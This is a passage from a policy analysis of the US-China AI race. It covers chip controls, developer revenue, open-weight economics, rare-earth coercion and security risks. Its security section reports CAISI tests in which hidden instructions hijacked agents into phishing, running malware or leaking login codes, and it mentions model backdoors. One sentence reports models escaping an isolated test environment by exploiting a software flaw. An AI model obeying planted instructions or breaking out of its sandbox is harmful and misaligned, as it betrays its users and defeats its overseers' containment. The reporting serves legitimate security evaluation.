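The difference on GitHub is about one extra copy per project every eight weeks. The shift in research is stronger evidence, but ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 controls and changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on. Jin and colleagues compare China with the United States to account for such worldwide changes, and describe their results as associations. Their evidence covers what Chinese researchers chose to study. It does not show that those researchers gained more from the new methods than they lost by having fewer chips.

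Both readings can be partly right. A shortage of chips may have pushed Chinese laboratories to become efficient and still left them less advanced than they would otherwise have been. Much of what they learn also helps their rivals, because they publish many of their methods and American companies can apply them on far more hardware.

The controls explain only part of the gap in compute. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch. They could not have matched American spending even without the controls, although the smuggling shows they would have bought many more chips.

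### Kaplan's finding

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. In December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, complicated that argument, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had dominated progress in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute these models take to train.

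This is credible partly because it is awkward for a company that wants tighter chip controls. It also means the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's abandoned framework would have missed most of those Claude models.

China has enough chips for a training run of that size. An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 20,000 of them would complete 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. China had the equivalent of around 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, though no single laboratory had more than a fraction of them. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop a large Chinese company from training a frontier model once it knows how.

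Learning how to build frontier AI is the expensive part, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. More chips speed up research, but less than proportionally, because researchers cannot divide every problem among more machines. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research 1.9 times as fast.

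Kaplan's finding therefore changes the case for chip controls without refuting it. Controls would slow the discovery of new methods and limit how many customers China can serve, but they would do little to stop China from using methods it already has. A stolen algorithm or a successful distillation campaign could spare a Chinese laboratory thousands of experiments, so if algorithms matter most, Washington may gain more from protecting laboratories' secrets than from stopping another shipment of chips.

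### What would separate the readings

The most useful figure would be the total compute that Chinese laboratories use, including failed experiments and rented chips. If DeepSeek had matched an American laboratory's results from a few months earlier with a fifth of the compute, that would be strong evidence of greater efficiency, whereas nearly equal compute would point to a gap in the controls that needed closing. Reports conflict even on which chips DeepSeek uses. JPMorganChase notes reports that it trained V4 on Huawei chips, while Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek's latest model as of May was trained on banned American chips.

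Anthropic's Mythos Preview helps test whether Chinese laboratories keep up mainly through distillation, because its limited release gave them little chance to copy its answers. If they matched its hacking abilities as quickly as they had matched those of openly available models, distillation could not be the main reason. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in cybersecurity. That fits Washington's account, but a shortage of chips for research would produce the same result.

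ByteDance and Tencent received H200 chips in the autumn of 2026, but many of their Chinese rivals did not. If the two companies' models improve noticeably faster than those rivals' models in 2027, that will be evidence that compute was holding them back, although both companies were already richer than most of those rivals, which could also explain the difference.

Huawei's supply of foreign memory chips is also running out and Nvidia has stopped shipping, so Chinese laboratories should feel the shortage more in 2027 than they did in 2026. If the controls work as Anthropic says, the American lead should keep growing. The lead grew in the autumn of 2026, but developers had obtained the chips for that autumn's models months earlier, before the stockpile ran out. If smuggling and distillation are much reduced and Chinese models are still only six to nine months behind at the end of 2027, it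 will be hard to argue that chips decide who leads.

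## Do the best models win the customers?

A lead in models brings a country money and influence only if customers choose its models. American developers are far ahead in revenue. But on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to models, Chinese models handled twice as much text as American ones in July 2026. Chinese models are much cheaper, and most of the industry's revenue comes from customers who don't use OpenRouter.

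### What developers earn

AI companies often state their revenue as a run rate, which extends income from a recent period to a full year. A company that earned $1 billion in October would have a run rate of $12 billion. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Figures for four Chinese developers come from *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, an article by the Chinese business outlet LatePost on Moonshot's plan to sell shares. The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar.

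| Developer | Revenue in 2026 | Latest run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion, July to September | $81 billion, October |
| OpenAI | | about $50 billion, November |
| Z.ai | $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion, August |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | over $800 million, August |
| Moonshot | | over $300 million, June |
| DeepSeek | $71 million, January to July | |

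The three Chinese run rates total about $2.7 billion, roughly a fiftieth of the Americans' $131 billion. Epoch AI estimated a higher share, with six leading Chinese firms earning about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, probably because the table leaves out larger Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

Companies also calculate run rates differently. LatePost notes that Z.ai and MiniMax have not made clear whether they use "ARR" to mean annual run rate or annual recurring revenue, which used to cover only subscriptions. OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a forecast of how much customers will use its products, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

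Actual sales avoid this problem. The growth rates Nolan gives imply that Anthropic earned about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, over 60 times as much as Z.ai and MiniMax together. The gap may have narrowed since then. In August, Z.ai's run rate was more than five times its first-half average and MiniMax's was more than three times its average, while Anthropic's run rate in October was about two and a half times its first-half average.

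Revenue can also shift quickly between American companies. Anthropic earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and twelve times as much in the same quarter a year later. OpenAI's revenue run rate hardly moved in October and November 2026, and ended about 20 per cent below the company's target. Forlini cites a report that attributes this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for programming, even though GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in the world on the Artificial Analysis index.

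This suggests that businesses spend more on the model they think is better, though it may not be the one an index ranks highest. It also counts against the second view's claim that a company can keep customers it wins early. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a Google memo, leaked in 2023, which said AI developers had "no moat", meaning nothing fundamental stopped one from overtaking another. OpenAI's experience fits the memo, but the company that overtook OpenAI was also American.

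### Who uses Chinese models

OpenRouter gives programmers a single account for models from many developers. To try another model, they usually have to change only its name in the code. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity there in July 2026 and American developers' models for about 33 per cent, but cautions that this is a snapshot of one platform.

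OpenRouter mainly serves programmers and companies that build AI into their own products and want to compare or combine models. Its figures leave out people who pay for ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a large cloud provider. A company that has settled on Claude has little reason to use a marketplace. OpenRouter's customers are therefore unusually willing to switch models and probably sensitive to price.

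Its shares also measure tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes, rather than spending. If Chinese tokens cost a tenth as much as American ones on average, a 66 per cent share of tokens would account for only about 17 per cent of spending.

Developers can gain a large share of OpenRouter quickly. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, gives two examples. Xiaomi, best known for phones and other devices, released its first MiMo models in 2025 and accounted for nearly a fifth of the platform's tokens within 12 months. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and was in the top three by the end of the month. Customers who adopt a model this quickly can also drop it quickly, and Forlini reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon has been gaining share on OpenRouter since late November. The July figures are therefore good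 evidence that Chinese models are cheap and capable enough for many programmers, but weak evidence that those programmers will keep using them.

The most capable open model is not always the most downloaded. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the best Chinese model at its release. In its first month, people downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1, and less than 5 per cent as often as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, over the same period after release. Yet Epoch AI scores Kimi K2 Thinking higher on its index, at 145.6 against 140.8 for the larger gpt-oss model. Size is a likely reason for the gap in downloads, since gpt-oss can run on a single data-centre chip and Kimi needs several. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use, because a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a programmer's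 automated tests may download the same file every day.

Surveys of firms usually measure whether they use AI, and less often whose AI they use. S&P Global found that Koreans mostly use American chatbots, which suggests that Chinese models can have a large share on OpenRouter but a small one among the general public of an allied country.

### The price of a finished task

In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin says Chinese models cost a tenth as much as frontier American ones. He thinks that for 98 per cent of customers, a small difference in quality "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". But customers are paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $131 billion a year, so many of them evidently think the difference is worth paying for.

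One reason is that a price per token can be misleading. A model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens, so if it costs a tenth as much per token but needs three times as many, each attempt costs 30 per cent as much. Failed attempts cost money too, and somebody may have to check the work. If a customer keeps trying until the model succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then:

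average cost of a finished task = (model cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ chance of success

The table combines assumed prices of $1 per attempt for an American model and 10 cents for a Chinese one with success rates that CAISI measured on two programming benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and 78 per cent on PortBench, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 and 44 per cent.

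| Benchmark | Cost of checking each attempt | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | nothing | $1.23 | $0.14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | $3 | $4.94 | $4.19 |
| PortBench | nothing | $1.28 | $0.23 |
| PortBench | $3 | $5.13 | $7.05 |

If software can check the result, the Chinese model is far cheaper on both benchmarks. If a person has to spend about five minutes checking each attempt, which costs $3 at $36 an hour, the Chinese model is only slightly cheaper on SWE-Bench Verified and the American one is cheaper on PortBench. The formula probably underestimates the weaker model's cost, because a model that has failed at a task once is more likely than average to fail at it again.

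This helps explain how Chinese models can process most of the tokens on OpenRouter while American companies earn most of the industry's money. Businesses have good reason to pay for the best model when mistakes would cost them more than the tokens do, and to use a cheap one for bulk work. It may also matter that some customers distrust Chinese suppliers on security grounds, and that Chinese developers lack the chips to serve everyone who wants their models. LatePost reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers for a time to save computing power for existing ones.

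American companies also compete with each other on price. Artificial Analysis found in November that Gemini 4 Neon did about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in demand far outweighed the lower prices.

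### How open-weight developers earn money

The developer of an open-weight model pays to train it, usually with money from investors or a parent company. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May 2026 from backers including Meituan and state-owned China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). DeepSeek began as a side project of a hedge fund.

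Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can host the model and sell access to it. These hosts have no training costs to recover, so they can profit by charging a little more than they spend on chips, electricity and staff. If one charges much more, another can undercut it with the same model. The developer has to stay close to the hosts' prices or lose customers to them. Prices therefore fall towards the cost of running the model, which leaves the developer little to pay for training the next one.

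An ordinary phone app costs almost nothing to provide to each additional user, but a model is expensive to run because every token uses computing power and electricity. Li Di, the founder of the Chinese AI company Nextie, makes this point in *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), an analysis of Z.ai's and MiniMax's accounts in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. Li thinks selling access by the token has returned AI developers to the cloud computing business, where customers pay for the resources they use.

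The two companies' gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, are low. Huxiu's *MiniMax与智谱上半年财报对比* (2026) reports that Z.ai's margin fell from 50 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 26.4 per cent a year later. MiniMax's fell to 17.9 per cent from 33.7 per cent in the previous half-year. These figures fit the theory, but Z.ai has another explanation. It used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' servers, but its cloud service now brings in 86.5 per cent of revenue, up from 15.2 per cent. Z.ai describes the cloud business as young and expects its margin to improve.

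After all expenses, including research, Z.ai lost about 2.2 yuan for every yuan of revenue in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax lost about $3 for every dollar. Anthropic did much better with closed models, making a profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of about 3 cents per dollar of revenue in the third. But keeping models closed does not guarantee a profit. Landymore puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion, which is more than a company with a $50 billion run rate takes in over three months.

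A developer can still earn money from a model it has published. Many customers prefer the developer's own service, which saves them from having to find chips and usually offers new versions first. LatePost reported in August that nearly 7 million people had signed up to use Z.ai's models through its programming interface. A published model can also attract customers to a company's other businesses. Alibaba, for example, rents out cloud computing, so a programmer who downloads Qwen may later pay Alibaba to run it.

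Developers can also charge the hosts. In late summer 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of the revenue from offering Kimi on their clouds, according to China Money Network. Tencent Technology reported that Moonshot wanted 30 per cent. An open-weight model can still carry a licence that restricts commercial use. Epoch lists Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted, though it lists Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. Revenue sharing would suit Moonshot especially well, because American clouds would supply the chips it lacks. The hosts would pass at least some of the charge on to customers, so Kimi would cost more.

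Developers can also avoid competing with hosts by keeping their weights private. According to Epoch, Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus without publishing their weights, while it gives away many other Qwen models. This lets it build a following with free models and charge for some of its better ones. More developers may keep their weights private, because Z.ai and MiniMax now have public shareholders who want profits and Beijing has been moving towards closing the most capable models for security reasons. But in August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

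### Twenty companies, two countries

Buyers seem to have plenty of companies to choose from, but much less choice if they are worried about which country a model comes from. Of the frontier models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, Chinese organisations released 48 per cent and American ones 41 per cent. On the Herfindahl index, which measures concentration as the sum of squared percentage shares, those two countries alone score 48² + 41² = 3,985, before counting the small shares of other countries. When Akimitsu treats each company separately, the index is only about 490.

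Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index value. That number is about 20 when suppliers are grouped by company and about two and a half when they are grouped by country. A French bank worried about prices, or about its supplier going bankrupt, can choose from a competitive market. If it is worried about another order like the one that cut off Fable, switching from Anthropic to OpenAI doesn't protect it, because the US government has authority over both.

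Open weights improve the bank's position somewhat. If the bank rents a Chinese model from a European host and the host raises its prices, the bank can run the same model elsewhere, but it has no guarantee of getting the next version.

A count of releases gives an obscure model the same weight as Claude. Token shares on OpenRouter give a country concentration index of about 5,450, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. If American companies earn ten times as much as Chinese ones, an index based on revenue would be about 8,350, equivalent to 1.2 countries. China leads in releases and tokens and the United States leads in revenue, but on all three measures buyers have the equivalent of fewer than three equal countries to choose from.

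### The threat to block Chinese models

Chinese models reach many of their users through American hosts. According to Epoch's records, these include Amazon and smaller companies such as Fireworks, which runs versions of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Together, which runs GLM-4.7.

In July 2026, after the announcement of Kimi K3, President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese AI models. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the United States could impose sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property through distillation. Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying", according to DW. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told DW that Kimi's success owed much to the talent, infrastructure and money behind it, but she expected American hostility to Chinese AI to grow.

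Washington's best-known measures in the following months did not go as far as that threat. In September three security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and in November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Neither measure bars American companies from running Chinese models. At the start of September, Moonshot was still negotiating with the three largest American cloud companies. They would have had little reason to talk if they had expected an immediate ban.

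A ban on hosting would cost Chinese developers future revenue from those clouds, and it would cost smaller American hosts some of their business. It would do less to stop companies from using copies they had already downloaded. Customers who gave up Chinese models would have to pay more for a closed American model or accept an American open-weight one, which might be weaker. OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025, scores 11 points below Kimi K2.6 on Epoch's index, a larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The American alternatives may be improving. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December 2026, and Forlini reports that early users liked it.

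If the United States banned Chinese models, companies in allied countries could keep using them and might have lower costs than their American competitors. But many of these companies rent computing power from American cloud providers, which would have to comply with the ban, and Washington could press allied governments to adopt the same rule, as it did with Huawei's network equipment. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable and more politically exposed fallback than most people assume. An ally that wanted to keep the option of using Chinese models might have to disagree openly with Washington.

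## What would allied states lose if a rival took the lead?

If Chinese companies built the best models and most of the world switched to them, the United States would lose income it earns today. Britain and Japan would lose much less, because they already pay foreign companies for their models and would mostly be paying different ones. But a rival could threaten to withhold its AI, sell allies products they later had to remove, expose them to insecure or censored models, or gain a military advantage. These losses differ greatly in size, and some don't depend on who has the best model.

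### Income

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $131 billion, or roughly 0.4 per cent of American GDP. If their customers moved to Chinese developers, the United States would lose the wages and profits that come from this revenue, and the tax on them. Since the profits are small or negative so far, the lost revenue would probably reduce research more than profits.

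Investors expect income from AI to grow greatly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the stock market valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million.

Few American allies have a leading developer to lose. Britain would risk jobs and research at Google DeepMind, though the profits already go to Alphabet. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea earn most of their AI income from chipmaking machines, chips and memory. They would keep much of that income as long as Chinese models ran on chips they help make, as many do now. They would lose far more if Huawei's chips also displaced Nvidia's, but China is much further behind in chips than in models.

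The gains from using AI are separate from the income earned by building it. Suppose the best model saves a British hospital £5 million a year, and an older open-weight model would save it £4 million. The developer of the best model can charge at most £1 million a year more than the older one costs to run, because above that price the hospital would save more by switching to the older model. The hospital keeps the rest of the saving whether its supplier is in San Francisco or Beijing. A Chinese lead would therefore cost a buyer little in normal times, if it could keep buying and had a good alternative.

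### Coercion

China has withheld rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and attached conditions to their sale. The metals' most valuable use is in strong magnets for electric cars, wind turbines, weapons and data centres. The EU gets 98 per cent of its rare-earth magnets from China, according to *China's rare-earth export restrictions*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Szczepanski, 2025).

| Date | China's decision | What followed |
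|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Requires export licences for seven heavy rare earths and related magnets | Exports fall sharply in April and May |
| 9 October 2025 | Adds five more metals, and foreign-made magnets containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths | China suspends these rules in November, a day before most would have taken effect |
| January 2026 | Tightens controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses | Japan's supply of several minerals shrinks |
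| 9 November 2026 | Extends the suspension of the October 2025 rules | The suspension now ends on 10 January 2027 |

China imposed the April controls in response to American tariffs, but they also hurt European companies. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or temporarily closed factories because they could not get magnets. China eventually granted licences and exports recovered, but even then European prices for rare earths reached up to six times the Chinese level, the IEA found. The latest extension of China's suspension of new controls lasts only two months, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China announced it while negotiating a longer trade deal with Washington.

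Japan is the clearest case of China using minerals to pressure an American ally. China's exports of key minerals to Japan began to slow in late 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi angered Beijing with remarks about Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Japanese official figures cited in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) show that Japan imported 13 tonnes of raw dysprosium, a rare earth used in car motors, in the first half of 2026, 82 per cent less than a year earlier. In four of those six months, it imported none from China.

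China cut some exports to Japan much more than others. In August, exports of unwrought tungsten were 94.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, while exports of rare-earth magnets were 17.1 per cent lower, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that the stalled goods were mainly related to the defence industry. But by July, Sugiyama and Suzuki's *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (2026) found signs in company filings that the shortage was starting to affect the wider economy.

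The IEA estimates that if China enforced all its rare-earth controls, production worth $6.5 trillion a year in other countries would be at risk, including over $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. This is the value of goods that need the metals, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The IEA's estimates for the cost of preparing are far lower. A stockpile covering a year of the exposed imports would have a net operating cost of about $200 million, and developing supplies outside China would need about $60 billion of investment over ten years.

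Countries are slow to escape this kind of dependence even after a warning. China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010. Japan responded by cutting its total use of rare earths by 30 per cent but was still vulnerable in 2026. New refineries in the United States and Malaysia reduced China's share of rare-earth refining from 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025. If planned projects finish on time, the share could fall to 70 per cent by 2035, according to Hiru News' *China's rare earth curbs put trillions at risk, says IEA*.

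A lead in models alone would give Beijing less power than this. A carmaker without dysprosium may have to stop production, but a hospital that loses access to the best model can use the next best. In the example above, the hospital would lose at most £1 million a year plus the cost of switching. However, Beijing could cut off a closed model much faster than a mineral. Washington's order in June led Anthropic to switch off Fable within hours.

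A Chinese government that controlled access to the best models could also set conditions. Companies applying for rare-earth licences have to say who will use the metals, which some consider sensitive information. Beijing could similarly make developers ask foreign customers what they wanted a model for, or refuse to serve arms manufacturers. It already treats military buyers of minerals differently. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of its gallium ban for ordinary American buyers, but kept a ban on sending goods with military uses to the US armed forces (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

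### The cost of replacing a rival's technology

A country may also decide by itself that a rival's technology is too risky to keep. Britain did this with Huawei's 5G equipment. In January 2020 the government thought it could manage the risk by keeping Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and limiting its share of the rest. Six months later it banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

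The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) attributes the decision mainly to a new American sanction. The sanction cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British experts said they could no longer guarantee the security of equipment built with substitutes. Britain therefore paid for the removal partly because its ally had sanctioned the supplier.

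Ministers told Parliament that their January and July 2020 decisions on Huawei would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years (House of Commons, *UK Telecommunications*, 2020). That is about £30 for each person in Britain. BT alone put its cost at £500 million (TechRadar, *Huawei ban reportedly cost BT half a billion pounds, CEO claims*). In January 2026, replacing Huawei equipment was still taking longer than expected, and London's 5G service had fallen behind that of other British cities (Tarre, *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, 2026).

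The delay may have cost more than the equipment. The research firm Assembly estimated the loss to the British economy at £18.2 billion, more than half of it from lower productivity. Huawei paid for the study, according to Computer Weekly's *5G roll-out delay could see £18.2bn hit to UK economy*, so the figure is best treated as a high estimate.

The American programme mostly pays small operators to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion. Operators complained that the shortfall was delaying the work, and the FCC borrowed the remaining $3.08 billion in March 2025. By the end of May 2026 it had approved $1.49 billion in claims. Operators had certified 53 of the 126 main projects as finished by mid-June,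 according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). In September the FCC repaid the loan with money from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

Replacing a Chinese model would usually be easier than replacing a telephone mast, although a bank or hospital would have to retest its systems. Replacing Chinese robots in a factory or Huawei chips in a data centre would be more like replacing the mast, because it means buying and installing new hardware. The cost would also grow with use, so Britain might pay little to replace a few hundred chatbots but a great deal to replace the AI in every tax office and hospital.

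Solar panels are a more encouraging precedent. German, Japanese and American companies led the industry in the early 2000s. Q-Cells of Germany, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. Chinese companies now make more than four-fifths of the world's panels. Panel prices fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s, partly because Chinese companies built very large factories. Western makers lost a market, but households and electricity companies got much cheaper power.

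Britain could lose the AI industry to China and still gain overall, as it did with solar panels, if it could keep getting new models. A solar panel already on a roof keeps producing electricity for decades, even if China stops selling new ones. Nobody can take back a downloaded open-weight model either, but it falls behind newer models within months.

### Security and censorship

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has studied whether Chinese models are easier for attackers to exploit. One danger is what CAISI calls agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or website and an AI agent that reads them may obey the attacker instead of its user.

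In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the data. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using the leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malicious software. The original R1 tried to leak login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

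Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tested it in a simulated office, hiding attacks with four different goals in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each case, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks designed for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones, although this second test covered only one goal and one way of delivering the attack.

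DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 was therefore not permanent among Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* proposes standards for trustworthy models and argues that no Chinese model "would come close" to meeting them. That claim seems too broad where hijacking is concerned, but GLM-5.2 did worse on other tests. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, and it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop software attacks. Those failures could harm Britain even if nobody there used GLM-5.2, because an attacker anywhere can download it.

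CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the DeepSeek results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI also published a good result for GLM-5.2, which a centre that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to do.

CAISI also measures political censorship by asking a model a set of questions and calculating the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agree with. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, as high as any Chinese model CAISI had tested, but only 7 per cent in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. A British ministry that tested the model only in English would miss most of the problem, and Chinese speakers in Britain, Australia or Singapore would be more exposed to it.

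Even in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with only about a quarter of the talking points. CAISI did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinions, so the size of this loss is unknown. The loss would probably grow if people came to rely on Chinese models for news and schoolwork, or if developers began to censor answers in other languages as heavily as those in Chinese.

Running a Chinese model on one's own machines removes some of these risks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on servers it controlled, so the weaknesses it found in GLM-5.2 were in the model itself, not in Z.ai's online service.

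| Risk | Using the developer's service in China | Running the weights on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can read users' questions | Yes | No, unless other software sends them out |
| The developer can withdraw or change the model | Yes | No, but it may not publish the next version |
| Attackers can hijack an agent | Yes | Yes |
| The model gives censored answers | Yes, and the service may add filters | Yes, though the owner can retrain it |
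| The model contains a hidden backdoor | Possibly | Possibly |

A backdoor is behaviour that a developer deliberately trains into a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. None of the benchmarks in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 tests for one. Owners of any agent, including an American one, can limit the damage from backdoors and hijacking by restricting what it may do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it sends money or deletes files.

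### Military and intelligence advantage

Amodei says China could dominate democracies militarily if it took the lead, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that an advantage matters only if it is big enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures and works reliably outside tests. China might have the better model for controlling drones and still lose them all to jamming.

The evidence for a military advantage is strongest in cyberattacks. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. Each full attempt cost about £65. None of those models finished the attack, but by July the best American models could, and Kimi K3 occasionally did. That month OpenAI disclosed that several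 of its models had broken out of a test environment it thought was isolated. They had found an unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's working systems.

Real attacks have been less impressive so far. The hackers who used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 broke into only a few of them, and had to check the AI's work because it invented some results. Woodward and Rogoyski note that known campaigns have relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. An ally can fix these without a frontier model.

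An intelligence agency could also use AI to sort through intercepted messages, or through stolen data it never had time to read. This is plausible, but agencies rarely publish their results, so outsiders cannot tell how much a better model would help.

There is much less evidence that a lead in models would decide a war. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare AI with combat aircraft, where a small fifth-generation fleet would do well against a larger second-generation one. They measure a country's power in AI by its total computing power and by how many frontier models it has in the latest and earlier generations. But they assume that AI will become an instrument of national power, and acknowledge that people can reasonably dispute this. Their model also allows for an adversary attacking the electricity, water or data centres that AI needs, so a country could lose its lead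 in AI during a war.

### How long a rival would have to lead

No one has measured how large a Chinese lead would have to be to cause each of these losses, but the cases above suggest rough answers.

| Loss | How far ahead the rival must be | How long it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Far enough for customers to notice | Months to lose customers, years to lose the research |
| Coercion | So far that the next-best model is a poor substitute | Years, while buyers become dependent |
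| Replacement cost | Not ahead at all, if its products are cheap | Years of buying and installing them |
| Insecure or censored models | Not ahead at all | As soon as people use them |
| Advantage in cyberattacks | Well ahead in finding and exploiting flaws | Weeks or months |
| Advantage on the battlefield | Well ahead in AI and able to build the weapons | Probably years |

Allied states could lose income faster than anything else, judging by how quickly Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue. A Chinese developer with a clearly better model might take customers just as quickly, if it had the chips to serve them and they trusted it. American developers could win those customers back with their next model, provided their investors and researchers had not already left.

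Dependence on a rival builds slowly. China's share of world production of the main type of high-performance magnet rose from about half in 2005 to 94 per cent in 2024. If China led in AI models by six to nine months, as the United States does now, an ally that lost access to Chinese models would have to use models six to nine months older. Most hospitals could manage with the older models. The threat would be far more serious if the gap were several years, or if the ally also relied on Chinese chips.

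In cybersecurity, even a lead of a few months could do damage. At the pace Britain's cyber centre measured, a country 18 months ahead would have had a model that could complete over half of an attack that its rival's model could barely begin. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A country with a much better model could therefore break into other countries' systems before they had repaired them, and the spies or malicious software it left behind could remain after its lead had ended.

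Armies with a better AI model would still need drones for it to control, and drone motors contain magnets. China already makes most of those magnets, so allied armies could run short of drones even while American models stayed ahead.

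## What can the United Kingdom and other allies build?

Britain can already run good AI models on computers inside the country, and it could probably train one a year or two behind the best. No American ally is close to matching OpenAI or Anthropic. Matching them costs more every year, and few people know how to do it.

### The price of entry

Woodward and Rogoyski collected rough estimates of a frontier developer's costs, some of them from consultancies. A cluster here means a group of chips wired together so they can train one model.

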